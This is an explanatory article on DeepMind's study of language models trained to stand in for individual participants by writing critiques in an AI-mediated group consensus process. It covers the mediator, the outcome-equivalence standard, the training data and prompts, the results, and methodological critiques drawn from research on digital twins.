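# Language models as stand-ins for individuals in group consensus-finding: the DeepMind digital representatives study

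## How the consensus-finding task works and where a stand-in enters

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained language models to stand in for individual people during one step of a group discussion. The group was trying to agree on a written statement about a disputed political question, and each model wrote the comments that one member would have made on a draft. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) found that when the models had been trained on such comments, predicted agreement with the final statement was about as high as when people wrote their own. Models without that training did clearly worse. Jarrett and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 and posted the full text on the preprint server arXiv in February 2025.

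In consensus-finding, a small group states its opinions, and a mediator writes a statement meant to win the group's agreement. In this study the mediator is a language model. A language model can also take the place of a particular person in the process, and the researchers call such a model a digital representative.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and it can produce whole paragraphs by doing this repeatedly. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, which adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. The mediator has 70 billion parameters. A user can steer a model's output with a prompt, a text that sets out the task. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the parameters, through a second, shorter round of training on examples of one task. The mediator and the digital representatives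 both started as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and then received different fine-tuning.

### One episode

Three to five people based in the UK open a web application and see the same question, usually about British public policy. They each rate how much they agree with the question rephrased as a claim ("We should ..."), which shows the researchers how divided the group is at the start. Each person then types an opinion. The data come from an earlier experiment, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Participants had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words, and the average opinion was 65 words long.

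One participant was asked whether there should be a fixed tax on wealth above £10 million. They wrote that the tax would narrow a growing gap and help pay for infrastructure, but that it should not be so high that it "puts wealthy individuals off from living here". The mediator drafted a statement from the whole group's opinions. The participant then wrote a critique of the draft, which the mediator uses to revise it. They liked the draft, found it close to their own answer and, given their worry about the rate, called 1% a fair figure. A critique can be mostly approval, as this one was, but the condition about the rate marks it as a particular person's.

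After receiving all the critiques, the mediator produces a revised statement. The participants read it and fill in a questionnaire about themselves, which ends the episode. A session covers three questions in about an hour.

This description, from Jarrett and colleagues, slightly simplifies the original procedure. In the experiment that Tessler and colleagues ran, the mediator offered several drafts, and the participants ranked them and critiqued the winner. They also ranked the revised statements. A digital representative only writes critiques, so it takes no part in the ranking.

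Participants never see each other's opinions or critiques. This is caucus mediation, in which the mediator deals with each side privately. It spares people the pressure to say what others want to hear, but it also removes body language and the chance to get to know the other participants. It also makes a stand-in's task much smaller. In an open conversation, a model replacing someone would have to answer the others turn by turn, whereas here it only has to write one short text, based on the question, the person's opinion, the draft and, optionally, other information about the person. The rest of the group could notice the replacement only through its effect on the revised statement.

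The model takes over only the critique. The person still writes the opinion, and the mediator is unchanged. The stand-in therefore starts with the person's view on the question in their own words, which is a far better starting point than their age or the party they vote for. Jarrett and colleagues name writing the opinion as the natural next step to hand over, which would leave the person out of the episode entirely.

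### The mediator

The mediator's first version had no critique stage. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups for their opinions, had Chinchilla generate candidate statements from them, and asked the same people to rate each candidate for quality and agreement on seven-point scales. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more, and used the agreement ratings to train a second model, which they called a reward model. It takes in a question, one person's opinion and a statement, and outputs a score for how strongly that person is likely to agree. In the digital representatives study, the same kind of model is called a payoff model.

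Given a new question and a set of opinions, the system generates 16 candidates, predicts each member's agreement with each candidate, combines the predictions into a score for the group, and returns the candidate with the highest score. How to combine them is a question about fairness, and Bakker and colleagues took a standard family of formulas from welfare economics. Where *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of person *i* in a group of *n*,

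$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter α (α ≥ 0, with a separate formula at α = 1) sets how much unequal satisfaction among group members lowers a statement's score. At α = 0, the score is the plain average. As α rises, the score gives more weight to the least satisfied members, and in the limit it depends only on the strongest dissenter. The main version used the average, but Bakker and colleagues also tried the alternatives and found no reliable difference in how participants rated the results.

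In one example from the study, three people gave their views on whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits across the board, citing pollution and road deaths. Another thought the limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted to reduce only some of the lower limits and improve enforcement. The consensus statement called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement near schools. It also included part of the first person's argument, adding that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

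Participants preferred these statements to those from models that were only prompted more than 70% of the time. In 65% of cases, they also preferred the best-liked statement to the best-liked opinion from the other people in their group. A different test matters more for the later work on stand-ins. Bakker and colleagues generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. The people left out agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on whose opinions were included. If they hadn't, replacing a person with a model could hardly have changed the outcome, and a stand-in would have passed any test based on it.

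By 2024 the system had gained the critique stage and a new name, the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It had also replaced averaging with what is in effect a simulated election, held before the group sees anything. The payoff model predicts how each member would rank the candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) says the method changed because an average assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences are comparable, and because it can reward people who exaggerate. The paper also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the approval the statements won.

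The machine's makers trained it throughout to produce statements that a group would endorse, not to argue for a position. It cannot check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

Its best-known result comes from a comparison with human mediators. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator, with training and a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after controlling for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether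 both kinds of statement included the minority's view.

The contest had no critique stage, so it gives no information about the step that a digital representative takes over. In three further sets of groups from the same work, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everybody wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher. An analysis of the texts suggests that critiques give dissenters more influence. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A stand-in that approved of every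 draft would therefore disadvantage dissenters the most.

The value of this approval is disputed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts the result but argues that it doesn't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found a wording that nobody minded enough to reject. The objection seems fair, since choosing statements by predicted approval favours acceptable wording whether or not anyone has reconsidered their view. Tessler and colleagues do have evidence that people's positions changed. After mediation, the balance between the two sides of a group shifted by about eight percentage points towards one of them, a sign of convergence, whereas groups who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But this evidence leaves open what caused the change.

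### What the stand-ins are for

Jarrett and colleagues took this mediator as given and treated it as a black box, with texts going in and a statement coming out. They call it a mechanism, meaning any procedure, such as an auction, that turns what participants say or do into a group outcome. A participant's payoff measures how much they favour the final outcome. A representative is faithful, roughly speaking, if replacing the person with it leaves the expected payoffs unchanged. The researchers estimated payoffs with a billion-parameter model instead of bringing people back to judge every new statement. Their main finding is therefore about agreement predicted by a model, and they write that future work needs validation by humans.

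The researchers wanted stand-ins because experiments with people are slow, and someone designing a mechanism will want to try many versions of it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by five of the nine people behind the digital representatives study, points out that collecting human data takes so much time and money that training a mechanism directly on people is rarely feasible. Simulated participants can go through as many rounds as the designer likes.

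DeepMind had used simulated participants before, in a game played with money rather than words. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), researchers recorded people playing a game in which they could keep money or pay it into a common fund, and trained neural networks to imitate them, including how they voted. They then searched for a rule for sharing out the fund that would win the networks' votes. Afterwards, new human players voted between this rule and its rivals. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the new rule beat a range of alternatives that the researchers had devised.

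This approach has a weakness that Tacchetti and colleagues describe as a paradox. A designer needs good models of people to find a good mechanism, but people behave differently under different mechanisms, and the data for the models come from the old one. Models that imitate people can also be inaccurate outside the conditions they were trained on. Critiques seem to have the same problem, because the digital representatives learned from responses to one mediator's drafts, while a designer with a new mediator wants to know how people would respond to drafts unlike those. One remedy the review describes is to alternate between improving the mechanism and collecting new human data.

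Jarrett and colleagues write that they trained the agents for simulation and do not advocate using them "as substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". A procedure improved with digital representatives still has to be tested with real people. They reason that nothing in the training rewards a representative for being factual or transparent, and that a model that imitates a person well will reproduce that person's biases. Some later projects have gone beyond simulation. *Habermolt* (2026), for instance, has agents deliberate on behalf of real people, on the argument that a faster mediator does not reduce the time participants must spend reading and writing.

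## Defining and training a digital representative

The most obvious standard for a stand-in is that it writes what the person would have written. People vary their words from one occasion to the next, so Jarrett and colleagues write π\*(*u*|*x*) for the probability that a person writes the text *u* in the situation *x*, which covers the question, the person's opinion and the draft. An exact copy would be as likely as the person to write any given text in any situation.

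They consider this test both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because the wording of a critique may not matter. As Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *HumanLM*, a paper on simulating internet users, "bad idea" and "not a good start" can express the same disagreement. If the mediator revises the draft in the same way after either phrase, an agent's preference between them makes no difference. Comparing only the relevant content of critiques would solve the problem, but content can seldom be cleanly separated from style.

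The test is too lax because no trained model matches a person exactly, and small errors can compound from step to step. This is a known problem in imitation learning, which trains an agent on recordings of someone else's actions. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a learner that makes one mistake may be unable to recover. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives conditions under which imitation by maximum likelihood, the method that Jarrett and colleagues use, avoids this growth. In their experiments a representative also acts only once, so its errors pass through a single revision. Compounding would matter more in a longer process, or if the representative also wrote the opinion.

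### From the same words to the same payoffs

Their alternative adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. Such a program often plans with a learned model of its surroundings. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the model doesn't have to predict everything, only what affects the planning. They compared models of an environment by how they perform with a given set of behaviours. Jarrett and colleagues turn this around and compare behaviours by how they perform with a given set of mechanisms. They define three kinds of equivalence between an agent and a person:

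- **Same actions.** The agent writes every text with the same probability as the person, in every situation.
- **Same one-step effect.** The mechanism responds once and the participants then act once. A scoring function assigns a number to the result, and the average score is the same with the agent as with the person. This must hold for every mechanism and every scoring function in a chosen set.
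- **Same expected payoffs.** The episode runs to the end, and only the final outcome receives a score. The average is the same with the agent as with the person, again for every mechanism and scoring function in the set.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that these conditions are nested. An agent with the same actions also has the same one-step effect, and an agent with the same one-step effect also has the same expected payoffs.

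The first half of the proof is immediate because identical actions have identical consequences. The second half works backwards from the payoffs at the end of an episode. Averaging the payoffs over the last step gives a number for each situation just before that step, and these numbers form a new scoring function. The proposition assumes that the chosen set contains every function produced this way. The agent and the person must therefore agree on the new function too, and repeating the argument extends their agreement back to the start of the episode.

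The reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent matches the content of a person's critiques, with the right probabilities, but always writes in one fixed style. If style never affects payoffs, the agent has the same expected payoffs as the person. But a scoring function that gives one point for any critique in a different style would sometimes give the person a point and never the agent, so their one-step effects differ. Because the one-step condition can fail an agent over differences that don't affect the outcome, Jarrett and colleagues chose outcome equivalence, which compares expected payoffs, as their standard. The argument follows a similar one in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), where a model judged over many steps may get irrelevant features wrong, such as the background of an image.

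Few agents will meet the standard exactly, so the researchers also define a measure of how far an agent falls short:

$$\text{Representativity}(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T},\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*, \tau)}\, Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi}, \tau)}\, Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here π\* is the behaviour of the real group, and π̃ is that of the same group with one or more members replaced. The mechanism τ turns behaviour into a final statement ω, and *f* gives the probability of each possible statement. *Q* assigns every participant a payoff from the statement, 𝔼 denotes an average, and ℒ measures the gap between the two sets of average payoffs. The maximum selects the mechanism and payoff function with the largest gap. Despite its name, representativity therefore measures discrepancy, so lower values are better and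 zero means outcome equivalence.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a group is discussing a tax, and one member would ask for a lower rate in 70% of the critiques she might write. The revised statement is worth 6 to her if the mediator receives this request and 4 if it does not. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4.

| Who writes the critique | Chance of asking for a lower rate | Expected payoff | Discrepancy |
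|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 70% | 5.4 | – |
| An agent that always asks | 100% | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| An agent that asks half the time | 50% | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| An agent that matches the 70% in different words | 70% | 5.4 | 0 |

Only the last agent is faithful. The agent that always asks has the largest discrepancy, even though it gets the person a better result than she would have got herself. This standard makes sense for simulation, since a designer wants to know how a mechanism will treat people as they are, but someone looking for an advocate would want a different one.

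An agent can also match a person's average payoff while producing different outcomes. If the person's critiques lead to statements worth either 6 or 4, with an average of 5.4, an agent whose critiques always lead to a statement worth 5.4 would pass. Adding more payoff functions makes the test harder to pass. If the set includes every possible way of scoring the final statement, a faithful agent's critiques must lead to each statement as often as the person's would.

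Whether an agent counts as faithful also depends on the mediator. If the mediator ignores critiques and always returns a statement worth 5, every agent in the table has the same expected payoff as the person. So does an agent that writes random words, and all of them count as faithful. A low discrepancy can therefore come from a good agent or from a mediator that ignores critiques. Jarrett and colleagues observed that their mediator disregards outlier critiques, so anyone using this standard should first check that a bad critique changes the outcome.

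An agent that seems faithful under one mediator could prove unfaithful under another that responds to differences in style the first ignored. If a second mediator acted only on polite requests, and the agent in the last row were blunt where the person is polite, the person would still expect 5.4 but the agent would get 4.0. If the set of mechanisms included both mediators, the agent's discrepancy would be 1.4, because the formula takes the larger gap.

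This is a practical problem because designers want to use representatives to test new mediators. The experiments estimated the gap for only one mediator and one payoff model, and did not search for the worst case. Only an exact copy is sure to pass with every mediator, so copying has some value as a training goal even though it is a poor test.

### The data and the training

The data came from an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, for which researchers wrote 175 questions by hand. They gave Chinchilla random samples of ten as examples and had it generate 10,000 more. They removed questions that were nonsensical, uncontentious or likely to provoke offensive comments, which left 5,645.

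The digital representatives study uses 1,662 episodes, with 2,290 participants and 6,872 opinions, each with its critique. Jarrett and colleagues put 1,332 episodes and 1,828 participants in a training set and kept 330 episodes and 462 participants for validation. No person or question appears in both sets.

This split makes the test harder and more useful because a model cannot score well on the validation set by memorising a person's views or the usual reactions to a question. The researchers trained shared models on everybody's critiques, rather than a separate model for each participant, and personalised them to a new person only through the prompt. Adding a person therefore requires some of that person's writing but no further training.

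They fine-tuned two sizes of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tilde{\pi}_\phi(u_i \mid x)\big]$$

where φ stands for the model's parameters, *u*ᵢ is the critique that participant *i* actually wrote, and *x* is the information in the prompt. The model assigns a probability to each successive piece of the critique, and training raises these probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum, which is easier to optimise.

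The researchers adjusted all the parameters with AdamW, a standard algorithm, using 128 examples per training step and a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. To prevent the models from memorising the training set, they tracked each model's perplexity on the validation set. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the critiques in that set. They kept the version of each model with the lowest perplexity, which came after 150 steps for the 1B model and 10 for the 30B model.

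At 128 examples per step, the 1B model trained on the equivalent of about three and a half passes over the training critiques. The 30B model trained on at most 1,280 critiques, less than a quarter of the set. The larger model probably learned mainly what a critique in this task looks like from fine-tuning, and relied on its original training and the prompt for the rest. Someone building a representative from a capable model may therefore need fewer examples than the dataset's size suggests.

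The researchers used the same validation set to decide when to stop training, to choose the contents of the prompt and to report their results. Reusing data in this way tends to make results look slightly better than they would on fresh data. The effect is probably small here, since they compared only a handful of prompts, but a separate test set would have ruled it out.

### What goes into the prompt

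To the question, opinion and draft that every prompt contains, Jarrett and colleagues tried adding four kinds of information:

- a demographic profile, including age, gender, region, ethnicity, education, religion, income and the party the person last voted for;
- the person's opinions on other questions from the same session;
- their critiques of the drafts on those questions;
- their position scores on those questions, in words such as "agree" or "strongly disagree".

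One example prompt concerns the participant who wanted a wealth tax that would not drive rich people away. It begins with a statement that a group is debating important questions. It then gives the participant's opinions and critiques from two earlier debates, one about the wealth tax and one about whether children should have to pass a literacy and numeracy test before leaving primary school. Next, it includes an instruction to write a critique that accurately represents the participant's opinion, followed by a new question, whether the government should spend more on science and technology research. It then gives the participant's long opinion in favour and a one-sentence draft that also supports more spending. The prompt ends with a label, after which the model has to write the critique.

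The example omits the drafts that the earlier critiques were about. On the school test, for instance, the participant wrote "Totally agree one hundred per cent with this", but the model isn't given the draft that "this" refers to. It can pick up the person's tone and readiness to approve, but has to infer from the opinion what kind of draft the person approved. A builder could easily test including the old drafts.

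The researchers fine-tuned a series of 1B models with different information in the prompt and measured the likelihood of the real critiques in the validation set. The person's opinions and critiques on other questions helped most. Either demographics or position scores alone did much worse. Adding demographics to the best prompt made almost no difference, so they left them out for simplicity.

Other work supports leaving demographic details out. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, had models predict people's survey answers from eight of their earlier answers. For the median model, adding a demographic profile reduced the error by only 3% in one survey and 1% in another. When the researchers gave each respondent someone else's profile at random, predicted stock ownership differed by 51 percentage points between two income groups when the groups were defined by the income in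 the prompt, but by only 2 points when they were defined by people's real incomes. A representative that followed the label would speak for a typical member of a group rather than for the individual.

Demographics look more useful when a model has less information about a person. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that had no special training. The models received information about users of a debate website and predicted whether each user agreed with a new statement. On a combined measure of accuracy, they averaged 50.5% with no information, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5% with the user's earlier stances and 57.8% with both. For political topics, replacing demographics with earlier stances improved predictions little or not at all. But these stances recorded only agreement or disagreement, much like the position scores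 that did badly in the DeepMind comparison. The DeepMind models also had the person's opinion on the question itself.

A large amount of personal data does not guarantee a good likeness. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are language models given data about real individuals and asked to answer as those individuals would. Twins given a person's answers to more than 500 questions had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics. The correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.145 to 0.197 but remained weak. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found a clearer benefit on hard questions, which a model answered badly without any personal information. Going from basic demographics to the fullest profile raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on hard questions and 2.2 on easy ones.

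The earlier critiques in the DeepMind prompt have an advantage over most of this data because they are examples of what the model has to write. They also show how long a person's critiques tend to be, how they spell and which phrases they favour, which makes their next critique easier to predict word for word. The comparison of prompts therefore shows what helps a model match wording. Jarrett and colleagues did not repeat the comparison using payoffs as the measure, and the prompt contents might rank differently on that measure.

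### Training for wording, judging by outcomes

The researchers define a good representative by the payoffs it leads to, but they trained their models to reproduce critiques. They suggest training directly for outcome equivalence as future work. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2020 why this could matter. A model with limited capacity may be able to match everything that affects planning, but only if it doesn't also have to match everything else. Maximum-likelihood training can miss that solution and produce a worse compromise. In their experiments on small control problems, models trained for value equivalence did better than models trained by maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was limited.

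Results from fine-tuning language models to imitate people are mixed. Wu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on people's online comments reproduced their tone but often took the opposite position. They got better results by rewarding a model for matching the beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communication behind a comment, as judged by another language model. This model outscored the best alternative on each of six datasets, by 16.3% on average. However, *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark with 2,788 people in groups of four, reports that fine-tuning on human discussions brought agents' stances closer to those of the participants. Reversed opinions also seem less likely in the DeepMind task than in comments on a new topic, because the DeepMind prompt states the person's view.

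Another objection to imitation is that the critique a person wrote is only one of many they could have written. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, and train a model to write replies that another language model cannot distinguish from the real person's. Human judges chose the trained model's chat replies over the real ones 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given only ordinary fine-tuning. This training method does not penalise a plausible reply for being worded differently from the real one, but it still rewards resemblance to the person, regardless of the reply's effect on a group.

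Training for outcomes would take more computation, because for each trial critique the mediator would have to produce a new statement and the payoff model would have to score it. The agent could also learn to exploit mistakes in the payoff model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem when their model began to produce replies that the judge scored as more human than the real ones, and they capped the reward to discourage it. If an agent were trained only on payoffs, nothing would keep its critiques close to the person's where the difference doesn't affect the current mediator's statement. Combining the two goals might partly protect against later changes to the mediator.

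## How well the agents stood in for the participants

Jarrett and colleagues tested four agents on people and questions that were not in the training data. Two were Chinchilla models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on participants' critiques. The other two were "vanilla" versions of the same models, without that fine-tuning. The researchers first compared the agents' critiques with the participants' own, then compared the group statements that resulted from each.

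### The critiques

One measure was the likelihood that the models assigned to the real critiques, which fine-tuning is designed to raise. Both fine-tuned models assigned higher probability to what people had written than the same models without fine-tuning, so the training carried over to new people. This is weaker evidence that the models captured individuals, because a model can also raise this likelihood by learning what critiques look like in general.

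For the other measure, the researchers used an autorater, a language model prompted to judge which of two texts is better or closer to a reference. The autorater was a large version of Google's PaLM 2, more than ten times the size of the agents. It compared each agent's critique with the person's own, and the researchers counted how often the agent's critique won. The ceiling was the score of the person's critique against itself. Fine-tuning and size both raised the win rate. In comparisons against other baselines, the fine-tuned 30B model came closer than the fine-tuned 1B model to the score of people's own critiques, and nearly matched it. Jarrett and colleagues do not give the autorater's instructions, so it is unclear how much its judgments depended on likeness to the person and how much on good writing.

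One example, from a discussion of a wealth tax, gives a better sense of the differences between the models:

| Who wrote it | Content of the critique |
|---|---|
| The participant | Supports some kind of tax, but warns that if it is too severe, wealthy people will take their money elsewhere |
| Vanilla 1B | Finds the government's reasons unclear, objects to the change and describes a plan to raise £45 billion |
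| Fine-tuned 1B | Agrees with the draft and says it "captures the nuances of the issue well" |
| Vanilla 30B | Doubts that the tax would help and would rather help people on low incomes to find jobs |
| Fine-tuned 30B | Agrees, but warns that a severe tax would make people leave and widen the gap |

The vanilla 30B critique is coherent, but it opposes a tax that the participant supports. The fine-tuned 1B critique supports the tax but leaves out the participant's condition, so a mediator reading it would not learn about the worry that wealthy people might leave. Only the fine-tuned 30B critique includes both the support and the condition. The researchers chose this single example, with one critique from each model, so it can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

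The participant prefaces the warning with "as I said earlier", presumably referring to their opinion. The agent's prompt contains that opinion, so the fine-tuned 30B model could have produced much of its critique by restating it. Restating can be appropriate, since a person whose concern is missing from the draft has good reason to repeat it, but it is easier than predicting how someone will react to a draft they have just read. A harder test would use only cases where a person raises a point that their opinion didn't contain, or accepts a draft that departs from it. A builder could also compare the agent with simply submitting the opinion as the critique. If that did as well, there would be little reason to train an agent.

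### The group statements

For the outcome tests, the researchers kept each episode's question, opinions and draft, but replaced either one randomly chosen participant's critique or the whole group's. The mediator then wrote a new revised statement, and the payoff model predicted how strongly the replaced participants would agree with it. The researchers compared this with the model's prediction for the statement based on the real critiques.

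When vanilla agents wrote the critiques, predicted payoffs fell clearly, whether the agents replaced one participant or a whole group. With fine-tuned agents, predicted payoffs fell little or not at all. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that the statements produced with fine-tuned agents were more or less equivalent to the originals, which is the standard of outcome equivalence they had set.

The autorater also compared the statements, with access to the draft and the real critiques. When an agent replaced one person, the four models scored similarly, and even the vanilla 1B model was only 13% below the ceiling. When agents replaced everyone, the vanilla 1B model fell to 30% below the ceiling, and the fine-tuned 30B model did notably better than the others.

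When a vanilla agent replaced one person, the payoff score clearly fell, but the autorater rated the statements about equally good. One possible reason is that the payoff score covers only the person replaced. A revised statement could lose the one clause that mattered to that person and still look much the same to an outside judge.

Replacing one critique is a weak test. Groups in the validation set had 4.2 members on average, so the mediator still received about three real critiques, as well as the replaced person's real opinion. Jarrett and colleagues also report, without measuring it, that the mediator tends to disregard outlier critiques. An agent that writes something irrelevant may therefore pass because the statement stays almost unchanged.

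This tendency seems to conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that revised statements gave extra weight to minority views. Both could be true if the mediator responds to a dissenter's clear objection but ignores a critique that fits neither the draft nor the discussion. The vanilla 1B model's remarks about £45 billion may be an example of such a critique. If so, an agent that writes a plausible objection on the wrong side, as the vanilla 30B model did, could distort the group's statement more than one that writes nonsense.

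Replacing every participant with an agent is more informative because no real critiques are left to compensate for a bad one. But the revised statement still starts from a draft based on people's real opinions, and the score could be high for that reason alone. In the original experiments by Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred the initial statement to the revised one about a third of the time, so a group of agents that approved of everything might reduce people's payoffs only slightly. To find out how much of the score depends on good critiques, a tester could run the mediator once with no critiques and once with "I agree" from every participant. The payoff loss in those runs would be a baseline for judging what "little or no" loss means.

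It would also help to run the mediator twice on the same real critiques. A language model can produce a different text each time, so some of the gap between an agent's statement and the original could come from this variation. Jarrett and colleagues describe their ceiling as the original statement compared with itself, but they don't specify whether the mediator wrote a new one for the comparison.

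### What the payoff score can miss

No participant read the statements that the agents helped to produce, so the payoff results depend on the kind of model that predicts agreement from a person's written opinion. Someone who supports a wealth tax might read the draft, realise that it would hit family farms, and ask for an exemption in their critique. If the payoff model uses only the opinion, it cannot account for this new concern, and an agent that never mentions farms would not score lower for the omission. The score would then be least sensitive to what a critique adds to an opinion, which is the hardest part for an agent to supply.

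The averaging is a separate problem, because gains and losses can cancel out if the differences keep their sign. The researchers calculated the "average element-wise difference" between the two sets of payoffs and do not mention taking absolute values. They also describe payoffs as being degraded, which suggests that they kept the sign. Suppose two people would each have a payoff of 5 with their own critiques, but with agents one gets 6 and the other gets 4. The differences of +1 and −1 average to 0, the same as for a perfect pair of agents, although both agents have changed the result for the person they represent. An agent that consistently favoured the majority at the expense of dissenters could therefore go unnoticed.

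Taking the absolute value of every difference would make the average 1 in this example, but it would introduce an error of its own. People would not write the same critique twice, and neither would a perfect agent, so any single pair of statements may differ in payoff by chance. Absolute values would count that chance variation against the agent. Outcome equivalence concerns expected payoffs, which suggests a better procedure:

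1. Sample several critiques from the agent for each person, and run the mediator on each.
2. Average the payoffs for that person, and subtract the payoff with the real critique.
3. Take the absolute value, and only then average across people.

The real critique remains a single sample, so some noise would survive, but errors in opposite directions could no longer cancel out between people.

The tests rely on one mediator and on opinions that people wrote themselves, and they cover a short span of time. The other opinions and critiques in an agent's prompt came from the same session, and a person's style, mood and politics are unlikely to change much within an hour. Someone who builds a representative from months-old material would need to test separately how quickly its resemblance to the person declines.

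### Comparison with a generic answer

An agent with no information about a person can still write a sensible critique of a draft, so a good score could reflect what it has learned about the task more than what it has learned about the individual. Jarrett and colleagues interpret the fine-tuned 30B model's results as a sign that it learned about both. The comparison of prompts gives this interpretation some support.

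Comparing the agent's critique with another participant's critique, and with a generic "I agree", would separate the two kinds of knowledge more directly. The researchers used additional baselines, which they label in their charts, but they report no result for either comparison in the text. The only baseline they name there is a group statement that people had selected in the original experiment. Statements written with one agent's critique were competitive with that statement, but this was again the weak test, in which all the other critiques were real.

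Research on digital twins shows how much a generic baseline can change the interpretation of a score. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had already done well in an earlier evaluation. Their average accuracy there was 72%, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again. But that evaluation did not compare them with models that had only demographic information. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article, and added the missing comparisons:

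| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. A model can score well on this measure by giving everybody a typical answer, because most people's answers are fairly close to typical. The correlation is harder to raise because it measures whether, on a given question, people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

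Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap between the two measures with newer models. Across 17 tasks, accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations between people and their twins on single items were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The twins did much better when the researchers correlated each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. It is easier to score well on this measure because nearly everyone agrees with some statements, and a twin can reproduce that pattern without any information about the person it represents.

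Zhang and Ma got more encouraging results when they asked twins to fill in a personality questionnaire. Twins given rich personal data did clearly better than those given only demographics. A smaller set of answers chosen for relevance to personality worked nearly as well as the full data, which suggests that the relevance of the information matters more than the amount.

Ordinary writing may be a poor source of relevant information about a person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's social-media posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each author. They compared the results with those of the same model without any posts and with values drawn from the distribution of scores in the population. The posts did not consistently improve on either baseline, and longer samples did not reliably reduce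 the error. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were far from the strongest available by then. They did best for people near the middle of a trait. For people with very high or very low scores, their estimates often stayed close to the average or were accurate at only one end of the scale.

When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 was the best at turning the scores into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in inferring a person's traits from their writing, which is harder than acting on a clear description.

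These results can't be used directly to estimate how faithful the DeepMind agents were. The twins were general models that received personal data in a prompt and weren't fine-tuned on the kind of response they had to produce. They picked answers on a scale, often on subjects their data didn't cover, and researchers compared each answer with the person's own. A digital representative is trained on real critiques and writes free text, which the outcome tests score by its effect on a group statement. Most importantly, it has the person's opinion on the question under discussion. In terms of Zhang and Ma's result, this information is about as relevant as possible, so one would expect a representative to follow the individual more closely than a survey twin does.

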